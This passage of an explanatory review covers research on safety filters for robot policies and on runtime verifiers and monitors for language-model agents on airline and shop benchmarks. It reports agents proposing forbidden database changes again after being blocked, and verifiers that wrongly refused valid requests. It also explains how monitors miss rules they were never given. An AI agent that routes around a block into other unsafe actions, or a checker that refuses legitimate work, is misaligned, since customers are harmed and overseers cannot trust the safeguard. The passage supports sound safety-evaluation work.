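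Rechecking the safety conditions looks best in the table, but it works only if the right conditions are listed. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the check missed all five. This is an instance of McCarthy's qualification problem. Listing too few conditions lets harmful actions through, while cancelling approvals after every change as a precaution brings back the false refusals.

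## What happens to a robot's task once a safety filter is switched on?

When a safety filter changes a command, the robot continues from a state that wasn't part of its plan. Whether it still finishes the task depends on how well the policy works from that state. In some experiments, adding a filter eliminated nearly all of a policy's successes, and in others it eliminated almost none.

### How a safe correction can spoil the task

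Many robot policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task 50 or 200 times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements from camera images and joint angles. Suppose the arm stayed within 3 centimetres of the same line in every demonstration while carrying its metal part. A worker then reaches across the bench, and the filter pushes the arm 12 centimetres to the left. The arm avoids a collision, but its camera shows the fixture from an angle that no demonstration included. Researchers call such a state out-of-distribution.

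In an unfamiliar state, the policy still outputs a command, but its training gives no reason to expect a good one. A poor command moves the arm further from familiar states, and the next command may be worse. The arm can therefore miss the fixture twenty seconds after the filter intervenes, long after the worker has gone. The filter's log would show only one brief, correct intervention.

A policy may also keep proposing a command that the filter blocks. Suppose a mobile robot always drives straight towards its goal, which is behind a long wall. A barrier function filter, which limits how fast the robot may approach the wall, removes the part of the command that points into the wall and leaves the part that runs along it. The robot slides sideways until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole command points into the wall, so the nearest safe command is to stand still. The policy's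 observations then stop changing, so it keeps proposing the same command and the robot never reaches the goal. This is called a deadlock, and it happens here even though the filter is working correctly.

In chattering, the robot swings back and forth near the limit instead of stopping. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, traced it to the short view of the usual predictive filter, which minimises the change to the next command only. The controller heads for the limit, and the filter steps in late with a strong correction that moves the machine back. A moment later the controller's own command is safe again, so the filter passes it, and the cycle repeats. Their version minimises the changes over the next $M$ commands:

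$$\min_{u_0,u_1,\dots}\;\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}w_j\,\big\|\pi(x_j)-u_j\big\|^2$$

Here $\pi(x_j)$ is the command the controller would propose at step $j$, $u_j$ is the safe command and $w_j$ is a weight. The filter predicts the controller's proposals by running the controller on its model of the machine. On a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, raising $M$ from 1 to 10 cut the average swing near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

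Chattering can also undermine safety. The filter's guarantee holds only while the model's errors stay within a known bound, and rapid reversals may cause larger errors than engineers measured during smoother movements. A longer horizon smooths the motion but wouldn't end a deadlock, because the controller would still be steering the robot somewhere the filter blocks.

### Braking without leaving the path

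If unfamiliar positions cause the failures, a filter could slow the robot down without moving it off its route. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter, called PACS, for diffusion policies. These policies turn random numbers step by step into a short sequence of actions like those in their training demonstrations.

PACS converts the sequence into a series of arm positions and computes the fastest movement through them that respects the joints' limits. Many times a second, it checks a short piece of this movement followed by a full stop along the same path. It calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be during that time, given bounds on the person's speed and on measurement errors. If the check succeeds, the arm continues. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping movement that passed. Either way, the arm stays on the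 path the policy chose. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so that slowing down doesn't by itself make its inputs unfamiliar.

Römer and colleagues used two kinds of safety rule. One, similar to the separation rule described earlier, requires the arm to be stationary whenever contact is possible. The other permits contact below an energy limit. For a fork near a person's eye, the limit was 0.001 joules, the energy of a one-kilogram object moving at about 4.5 centimetres per second.

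In the first simulations, a ball moved across the table while the robot attempted three standard tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

| Control of the arm | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS pipeline, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
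| Barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, stop before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, limited contact energy | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

How much the filter lowers the success rate depends on which unfiltered result serves as the baseline. The policy outputs gripper movements, which the original controller follows directly. PACS works with joint angles, so another program must convert the movements first, and Römer and colleagues think small conversion errors account for most of the drop in success on the nut task. Compared with the same pipeline with its filter off (70%), braking made almost no difference. Compared with the original controller (91%), the whole package lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. The 70% baseline isolates the effect of braking, but an engineer deciding whether to install PACS on this simulated robot would need to compare it with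 91%. The barrier function also used the joint conversion, so it too should be compared with 70%.

Staying on the path wasn't enough by itself. A version of PACS that planned a separate movement for each action, instead of one for the whole sequence, averaged only 41% to 44%.

### Thirty runs beside a person

On a real Franka arm, Römer and colleagues avoided the conversion by training policies that output joint movements. The arm sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table, picked a block out of a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They tested the vision-language-action model SmolVLA, a second policy, only on the handover because it struggled with the other tasks. They ran each condition 30 times.

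| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Safe success, filter off | Time in violation, filter off | Success with PACS, all safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, diffusion | 77% | 0% | 67% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion | 100% | 0% | 32% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 0% | 41% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 63% | 0% | 85% | 63% |
| Average | 79% | 0% | 56% | 80% |

The policies had a safe success rate of zero because they broke a safety rule in every unfiltered run, but this doesn't mean that the arm struck someone each time. In the sorting task, the arm broke the rule whenever it was moving and could have reached the person before stopping. The other tasks used the same kind of worst-case test with an energy limit. The policies broke these rules because nothing in their demonstrations had taught them to slow down for a person.

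For the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier function filter, and the success rate fell to 43%, compared with 80% for PACS. Plots of the arm's movements show that the barrier function pushed the arm away from the person and into positions absent from the demonstrations. The policy often failed to recover, and when it did recover, it usually took a few seconds.

Thirty runs are enough to support that difference. If 13 of 30 runs succeed with one filter and 24 of 30 with the other, the 95% interval for the true difference is about 12 to 56 percentage points. But thirty runs are too few to show that PACS does not reduce task success. Römer and colleagues predicted that PACS would keep the success rate within 5 points of the unfiltered policy's rate. In the sorting task the two rates differ by 3 points, but the 95% interval is about −17 to 24 points. Pooling all 120 runs per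 condition still leaves about 10 points of uncertainty in either direction.

The tests also used a single barrier function design, which earlier researchers had developed for food preparation, to represent a large family of filters. As the example of the robot driving towards the wall showed, how such a filter behaves depends heavily on the settings its designer chooses. Other settings might have disturbed the arm less, though any filter that pushes the arm aside can move it into unfamiliar positions.

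### When the obstacle doesn't move away

Braking on the path works if the obstacle eventually leaves. For example, when a person takes a block and withdraws their hand, the arm continues. If someone leaves a toolbox on the path, PACS stops the arm in front of it, and the arm stays there. Römer and colleagues therefore describe their method as one for moving obstacles.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied the case where the arm has to go around an obstacle. They placed an obstacle on the direct route in two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and used a barrier function as the safety filter. Their remedy was to change the training demonstrations. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more, which were either also ordinary, took curved and sideways routes on an empty table, or went over and around an obstacle.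 Each success rate comes from 20 real runs.

| Task | Model | No filter, ordinary | Filter, ordinary | Filter, varied routes | Filter, avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponge | π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge | GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer | GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every unfiltered run hit the obstacle, so none was a safe success. There were no collisions with the filter, but its effect on task success varied. It nearly eliminated π0.5's successes and reduced GR00T N1.5's on the drawer task, but left GR00T's sponge results about the same. π0.5's fall from six successes to one on the sponge task is only slightly larger than chance would easily explain. Its recovery from one success to 13 or 15 is much harder to attribute to chance.

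The result with varied routes is more useful, because the people who recorded the demonstrations didn't need to know what obstacle the robot would meet. Variety also mattered more than quantity. With the total number of demonstrations fixed, success on the sponge task rose as the number of routes around the obstacle increased from one to three. Adding 50 varied demonstrations instead of 150 still gave a 50% success rate.

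Huang and colleagues support this with a short proof. If the states in the extra demonstrations resemble the states under filtering more than those in the ordinary demonstrations do, then any mixture of the two is also a closer match than the ordinary demonstrations alone. The proof doesn't show whether a given set of demonstrations meets that condition, but the robot runs are evidence that theirs did. The filter was still needed with the varied demonstrations. Without it, 20% of π0.5's runs on the sponge task ended in a collision when the obstacles were familiar, and 50% did when they were unfamiliar.

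A filter can also raise the success rate, since a robot that crashes will often fail its task. *CrossSafe* (2026) tested one learned filter on several kinds of robot arm. On a Franka arm not used to train the filter, the collision rate fell from 66.0% to 60.4% and the success rate rose from 40.4% to 45.2%. The filter was far from strict, since most runs still included a collision.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses a filter to help the robot complete its task. The system scores whether the camera can see the object, whether the view resembles the training images, and whether the gripper could take a good hold. A network estimates the lowest score the robot will reach later in the run if it takes the proposed action. When the estimate falls towards zero, the system shifts the action in the direction that raises it, which steers the arm back to states from which its policy usually succeeds.

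The network learned from about 500 runs per task, about 40% of them failures, in a simulator built from photographs of the scene. Ahmed and Begum report consistent success on a real Franka arm under disturbances that made the unaided policy fail. The assurance rests on experiments and covers only conditions like those in the simulator, such as objects displaced by up to 5 centimetres. It also covers only task completion, so a robot working near people would still need a filter to protect them, and the network and that filter could make opposite corrections.

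### Training a policy with the filter running

A policy that learns by trial and error can practise with the filter switched on, so that the corrected movements become part of its normal experience. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested three changes to training on the Crazyflie. They passed every practice action through the filter, penalised the policy for needing corrections, and began each practice run from a state in which the filter could find a safe way forward. The penalty changes the reward to

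$$R_\alpha=R-\alpha\,\big\|a-F(s,a)\big\|^2$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $F(s,a)$ is the action after filtering and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In simulation tests of every combination of the three techniques, filtering the actions cut violations during training to almost none. Penalising corrections made the drone's commands smoother and raised its return if $\alpha$ was well chosen. Starting from safe states sped up learning and improved the final result. Using all three together gave the highest return.

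The simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight whose outer edges lay slightly beyond the permitted area. A perfect flight would score 250 but break the limits.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
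| With filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| With filter, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

In the top row, switching the filter on lowered the return by 22 points, even though the physics and the policy stayed the same. Part of that loss comes from staying inside the limits, and no training can remove it. Training with the filter recovered 14 points.

On the real drone, with five flights per controller, the policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5 out of a maximum of 375. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1, a gain of 20%. A policy trained without the filter but with a simple penalty for breaking limits scored 311.7, so most of the gain is available without filtering during training. The filter's stronger advantage is preventing violations while the policy learns, which matters if it learns on a real machine. In simulation, the filter made each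 training step about five times slower, though the policy needed fewer steps.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found a larger benefit from training with a safety filter in a harder setting. In their game, one four-legged robot tries to get past another to a touchdown line, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They compared a policy trained with a filter to four policies trained without one, testing each with and without the same filter. In the symmetric version of the game, adding the filter after training made those four policies safer by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than about 7 points. With the filter on, they won 41% to 54% of their games, while the policy trained with it won 76.5%.

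Wu and colleagues attribute this to the other policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, which the filter overrode. When one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter lowered the win rate of the strongest of the four from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues also played their robot against a person for ten rounds in each role, and it won 70% of the rounds in both. They ran the rival policies without a filter in those rounds, so the real games don't show how much of the benefit came from training with a filter and how much from having one.

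### Must a filtered policy end up worse?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that it need not, if the filter is perfect. Start with all the states from which the robot can stay safe for ever. In such a state $s$, let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep it among them. A perfect filter turns every proposal into one of these actions and never changes a proposal that already is one:

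$$F(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\;\text{ for every }a,\qquad F(s,a)=a\;\text{ for every }a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Let $V(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$. A policy in the filtered environment can propose anything, and it looks for the proposal with the best result after filtering. Since the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, searching over all proposals is the same as searching over the safe actions alone:

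$$\max_{a}\big\{R(s,F(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,F(s,a)]\big\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\big\}$$

The two problems therefore have the same best return. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered environment, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return possible without breaking the rule, as long as the policy runs through the same filter.

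The theorem uses the best safe policy as its benchmark, so it doesn't guarantee as high a return as a policy that ignores the limits. It also assumes that every run starts in a state that can be kept safe, and that the robot's behaviour, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time. The result applies only once training has succeeded and doesn't limit how long that takes, which may explain why penalising corrections helped the drone even though the theorem doesn't require a penalty.

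The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. A filter that blocks some safe actions limits how well the robot can perform, however it is trained. In the earlier wall example, one barrier function filter made the robot miss a deadline it could have met while still braking in time. That filter caps the speed whatever the policy proposes, so a retrained policy would miss the deadline too.

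Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car. One filter simulated a stopping manoeuvre before allowing each action, and it prevented every violation in five training runs on each of two tasks. Final returns matched or exceeded those of policies trained without a filter. A faster filter that relied on a neural network let some violations through. In Wu and colleagues' games, which also used a learned filter, the filtered policy still broke a safety rule in about 10% of simulated matches.

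### Removing or changing the filter after training

A policy trained with a filter may depend on it. The drone policy with $\alpha=1$ scored 214.1 with its filter and 31.2 without. Its penalty for being corrected was small, so training did not push it strongly to stay inside the limits by itself. With $\alpha=10$, the average return was the same with or without the filter, but the drone still broke the limits once the filter was off.

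A runtime safety filter is harder to use on a humanoid robot because the robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs a barrier function filter only during training, and adds a reward for proposing actions that already satisfy the barrier condition. The paper compares the parts of this method on a simple simulated task, steering a point past obstacles to a goal, with 1,000 random layouts.

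| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward | | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter switched off, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. Adding the reward to training made up most of the loss, but training with the reward alone worked almost as well as training with both. Using both had a clearer advantage when the point's movements were noisy, at 91.7% against 87.6%. Even for the best policy, switching the filter off raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%.

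On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy trained with both steered round obstacles when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues do not give success rates for these runs. With no filter running, the humanoid's safety depends on what the policy learned.

Most of these experiments only switch a filter on or off, but engineers are more likely to adjust a filter than to remove it. Small adjustments can be harmless. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained drone policies with a filter that minimised the change to one command, then flew them with one that looked two commands ahead. They also refitted the filter's model to real data for the real flights, and the policies still did well.

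Tightening the filter's limit after training could do more damage than loosening it. Suppose a drone learned to turn just inside a boundary at 95 centimetres, and engineers later move the boundary to 80. Along much of its route, the policy will propose commands that the filter blocks, much as if it had never trained with a filter. Loosening the limit is safer for a policy that learned to turn by itself, because the new filter passes its usual commands unchanged. But a policy that relied on the filter to turn it round will fly on to the new boundary, through states it never encountered in training. After either change, the optimality theorem no longer covers the old policy, and its earlier success rate, even if measured with the filter on, applies to a different system.

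## What happens when a software agent's action is blocked?

Software actions are easier to rehearse than a robot's movements. Before a program deletes files or changes a server, an engineer can often do a dry run, which predicts the result of an action without carrying it out. If the dry run predicts only whether the system will permit the action, or only what the action will change, the live system can still refuse the action or fail to complete it.

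### What a dry run checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, uses access policies to decide who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions. Its policy simulator applies these policies to a hypothetical request. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, it returns "allowed" or "denied" for each action and resource. Unlike a robot simulator, which models the world, this simulator models the system that enforces the policies.

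The live service can still refuse a request that passed simulation, because the simulator doesn't use the request's real conditions. Suppose a company lets its staff delete storage only from the office network. An engineer who enters the office's network address in the simulator gets "allowed", but the same request from home fails. The simulator also omits resource control policies, which limit access to an organisation's resources, and its results can differ from the live service's when a private network connection has its own policy. AWS therefore recommends checking the policies in the live environment after simulation. The simulator also can't detect obstacles unrelated to permissions, such as a storage container that can't be deleted because it still holds files.

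Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and networks from a written description, has a dry run. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of the system, compares it with the description and lists the changes needed to make them match. Because planning only reads the system, an account with permission to view servers but not create them can produce a plan without errors that the cloud service then refuses to carry out. Someone else may also change the system after the plan is made. According to HashiCorp's *modes and options*, the hosted version of Terraform discards a saved plan if this happens before anyone confirms it, which prevents one kind of outdated approval.

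A refusal can come after some of the changes have gone through. Suppose a plan creates a database and then a server that uses it, and the cloud service refuses to create the server. Terraform records what it has changed and stops, leaving the database without its server. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* warns that Terraform doesn't automatically undo the completed changes and that the system may be left in an invalid state.

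### Unsafe success in customer service

An engineer can read Terraform's error message and decide what to do next, but a language-model agent has to make that decision itself. Several groups have tested such agents on τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer of an imaginary airline or shop. It talks to the customer, uses software tools to read and change a database, and has to follow a written company policy. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one.

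*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,970 of these conversations with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest design, the model's actions took effect immediately. In another, the same model also acted as a verifier, checking each proposed action against explicit policy rules. If it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could revise. An audit program later searched the logs for violations to separate safe successes from unsafe ones.

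| Model and setting | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

A third design, whose verifier had only general instructions, produced the highest safe success rate in the study, 5.3% for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks. The "tax" in the paper's title refers mainly to extra computation. The designs with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

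*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, attributes the low rate of safe success to agents turning to other unsafe actions after a block. The table gives only limited support for this, because agents without a verifier also had almost no safe successes. Most of the problem was therefore present before any verifier intervened.

Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions. Their results section measures this as a share of proposals (94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop), but their introduction and conclusion describe it as a share of episodes. The two can be very different because the verifier could reject up to three proposals in one turn, after which the system accepted the last one by default so that the conversation could continue. An agent that proposed a forbidden change three times would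 add three interceptions to the count and still make the change.

The verifier must have missed some kinds of violation almost every time, because neither default acceptance nor random misses can explain the low rate of safe success. It had instructions to approve certain types of action in which the audit later counted violations. Default acceptance happened in 28 of the 1,980 conversations with a verifier, and only one of those ended in success. If the verifier missed 5.9% of non-compliant proposals independently, an agent that made five of them would still have a 74% chance of finishing without a violation. But only about 3% of GPT-OSS-20B's successes in the shop were safe. Random misses would produce such a low share only if each conversation contained nearly 60 non-compliant proposals, and conversations averaged 26 model calls of any kind.

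### Fixed checks that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes checks written in ordinary code instead of performed by a language model. The airline tools in τ²-bench will carry out a well-formed request even if company policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without an error message. Reddy and colleagues added four checks that read the proposed change and the current database, then either allow the change or reject it with a reason. One check blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status make the booking eligible.

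The checks raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 conversations in each condition. A repeat with 750 per condition gave almost the same result, 30.8% and 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as its average probability of solving a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26% across the tasks. Most of the improvement was on tasks where a check rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Success on the other tasks rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

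Blocking an action can raise the success rate because in many of these tasks the customer asks for something forbidden, so the database should end up unchanged. If a check stops a forbidden cancellation, for example, the database is still correct even if the agent handles the rest of the conversation clumsily.

Reddy and colleagues tested the quality of the checks by comparing each rejected change with the benchmark's correct solution. They also tested a fifth check, on the cheapest fares, that was not among the final four.

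| What the check examines | Changes rejected | Rejected although part of the correct solution | Success after removing the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 0 | Lower |
| Whether the agent read the record first | 90 | 20 | Higher |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | Higher |
| Rules for the cheapest fares | 18 | 3 | Higher |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | Higher |

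One check produced nearly all the benefit. The baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, and because it was fixed code, it would have made the same mistake every time. Some rejections in the third column were not false refusals, however. An agent that changes a record without reading it first breaks that check's rule, even if the change is right.

Similar checks didn't help in the shop, where the tools already enforce their own rules. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance, and a coding error in the checks had blocked some corrected requests. Reddy and colleagues tested the airline checks on the same 50 tasks they had looked at when writing them, so the benefit could be smaller on new tasks.

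### Valid requests that the enforcer refused

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found no significant benefit from checks in 2,160 τ²-bench conversations with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Without checks, 11.1% of conversations included a change to the database on a task that called for none (19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of shop conversations). In the strictest condition, GPT-4.1-mini checked each change, the agent had two chances to correct a rejected one, and the system ended the conversation if the change still failed. In two milder conditions, a change that failed the check could still go ahead.

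For each combination of model and setting, Im compared the strictest condition against a condition without checks. None of the differences was significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, but this doesn't show that the checks had no effect. With GPT-4.1-mini on the airline tasks, there were 11 matched pairs of conversations in which a forbidden change occurred only without the checks, and 4 in which one occurred only with them. The checks may have helped there, but the difference could also be due to chance.

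The checks may have harmed GPT-4.1's performance in the shop. In 17 pairs, the agent correctly made or withheld a change only without the checks, compared with 4 pairs in which it did so only with them. Im traced two of the failures to the evidence given to the verifier, which included only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, a customer asked for a permitted change to an order, but the order status showing that it was permitted began at character 950 of a tool's output. The verifier rejected the change five times, and the system ended the conversation. In the other, the shortened record left out the early messages in which the customer had proved their identity.

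Both were false refusals, since the request was valid but the verifier lacked the evidence to confirm it. This problem was probably more common in the shop, where 59.4% of tool outputs were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% for the airline. Im didn't measure how many of the other failures had the same cause.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, counted refusals in a simulation of medical evacuation. The agent arranges flights and shares casualty records under rules about where records may go and who must authorise each step. The enforcer applies each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world, tests the rules there, and carries out the call only if the copy passes.

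With a very small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, the enforcer blocked an average of 4.6 calls per harmless episode and 2.4 per episode when the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the agent's input. No agent reached a forbidden state with the enforcer on. With it off, agents reached one in 6 of 12 episodes with the planted instruction and 1 of 12 harmless episodes. Some of the 4.6 refusals may have been correct, because a small model may propose a forbidden step while working on a harmless request. Kekatos and colleagues don't report how many of these episodes ended with the task complete, so it is unknown how many tasks failed because of the enforcer.

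Testing the rules on randomly generated scenarios revealed one clear source of false refusals. Two rules looked up the same authorisation under different names, so the enforcer refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data link. The hand-written tests had missed this mistake.

### Recovering after a refusal

In a second experiment, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the language model with a planning program. The program had no information about the rules for releasing records, but it could use the reason attached to a refusal. It tried the next medical facility if the destination was forbidden, and requested an authorisation if one was missing.

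Over 400 missions, the enforcer cut the share that broke a rule from 77% to zero, while the share that delivered the casualty record fell from 100% to 85%. The program received a refusal in 308 missions and then made a permitted delivery in 248 of them, or 80.5%. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so failing was the correct outcome. The program therefore recovered whenever it could, which took a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. The researchers had programmed the right response to each kind of refusal, so the result doesn't show that a language model would recover as often.

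Sah and colleagues measured recovery in language models as the share of conversations with a blocked action or a tool error that still ended in success. They report a range from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks to near zero on the shop tasks. The near-zero figure is weak evidence because it refers to rejections on safety grounds, and the paper counts only three of these for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. On the paper's other measure, policy recovery, GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.4% on the shop tasks.

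Recovery rates also need comparing with how often the agents succeeded when nothing went wrong:

| What happened during the conversation | Success |
| --- | --- |
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

The agents did almost as well after a rejection alone as in trouble-free conversations, but they did badly in both. They did much worse when they met both a rejection and a tool error, perhaps because those tasks were harder to begin with.

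One of the paper's examples shows a good recovery. A customer asks to cancel a cheap ticket for a full refund, saying that the booking is ten hours old. The database shows that it is more than a day old, and the verifier blocks the refund. GPT-OSS-20B then explains the rule, holds to it when the customer objects, and transfers the conversation to a human colleague, which the benchmark scores as a success. Sah and colleagues present this as a safe recovery, yet they report a safe success rate of 0% for this combination of model, setting and verifier. The audit may therefore have been stricter than the researchers' own reading of the logs. They checked the audit with another run of GPT-OSS-20B rather than with human labels.

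Other agents repeated themselves. In the 28 conversations with three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time. Reddy and colleagues describe a task in which a check fired repeatedly and the agent failed all five attempts.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that a refusal puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training, as happens to a robot when a filter pushes it off course. The number of mistakes could then grow with the square of the task's length, but none of the studies in their survey tested this idea. They also give the verifier-tax findings their lowest certainty grade because no one has independently reproduced the figures.

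### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so τ²-bench counts it as a failure, and a check that prevents it can raise the score. Sah and colleagues' audit also counts violations that leave the database correct. Reddy and colleagues don't report a safe success rate, so their 42.0% isn't comparable with the rates below 5%. Overall success rates on the airline tasks are comparable. They rose from 22.7% to 23.3% for GPT-OSS-20B with a verifier and from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o-mini with fixed checks.

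Model strength doesn't explain this remaining difference very well. GLM-4-9B started at 28.7%, close to GPT-4o-mini, but gained nothing in overall success. The fixed checks also helped a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, whose success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result comes from a single experiment, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

The quality of the checks is a better explanation. Reddy and colleagues' most useful check read the booking directly from the database and never blocked a change that the correct solution required. The verifiers in the other two studies were small language models. One had instructions with gaps, and the other had an incomplete record. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing such verifiers with programmed checks for data that must come from a reliable source. But the studies also used different versions of the benchmark, and none compared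 the two kinds of check on the same agent and tasks.

Feedback may matter too. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain could come from the reason attached to each rejection rather than the block itself, but they didn't test rejections without reasons. The agents in the other studies also received reasons, so feedback alone isn't enough, though a correct reason is probably more useful than a mistaken one.

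A study can also reach the wrong conclusion if it uses a language model to judge success. Im had two people label 120 conversations, and they confirmed 11 forbidden changes. GPT-4.1-mini, judging from the transcripts, passed all 11. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When Im also gave it the company policy, it caught all 11 but rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had marked as fully correct. The benchmark's database comparison rejected all 11. If a judge passes forbidden changes, an enforcer that prevents them can appear to reduce success.

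### A proved plan with a runtime monitor

In the studies so far, an enforcer checked one action at a time and the agent had to find another way after a refusal. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan first, and a theorem prover checks it before any tool runs. The prover tests whether each call meets the tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every possible path obeys the company's rules.

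For example, the agent may plan to look up a booking and cancel it if it is less than 24 hours old. If the policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown, the prover rejects the plan and reports the missing step. The agent can try to repair the plan up to eight times.

Soteria still checks every call at runtime, for three reasons. Some plans remain only partly proved after eight attempts, and the system uses the best one available. A language model carries out the plan and may depart from it. The proof also assumes that each tool follows its written contract. Soteria aborts if a tool's result contradicts its contract.

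He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Safe success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Safe success | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan without proof | 54% | 44% | 13 | 58% | 32% | 27 |
| Proof added | 56% | 46% | 10 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Ready-made sub-plans added | 54% | 50% | 12 | 62% | 38% | 22 |
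| Runtime monitor added | 60% | 60% | 0 | 62% | 62% | 0 |

The sub-plans are proved procedures for common jobs, such as cancellations, that the agent can combine into a larger plan. With them, the prover fully verified 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans. The model still committed 12 violations without the monitor, so most of them probably happened because it didn't follow its plan.

When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for the remaining steps. Removing violations didn't reduce overall success in this experiment. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, safe success rose from 52% without guardrails to 88% with the complete system on the airline tasks, and from 46.5% to 90.4% in the shop. The complete system cost 2.5 times as much per airline task, mainly because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

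The results were less favourable on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and documents. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of 43 tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria. However, more than half of the unguarded completions had broken a rule, and safe success rose from 11.6% to 18.6% with Soteria, a difference of only three tasks.

Soteria's record of zero violations covers only the rules that He and colleagues gave the monitor, because their evaluation used the same list. A language model drafted these rules from the policy documents, and the researchers corrected them by hand. While auditing the results, they found that some rules were wrong and others were missing. Neither the proof nor the monitor covers violations of rules that aren't on the list.

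## What has happened on machines in use?

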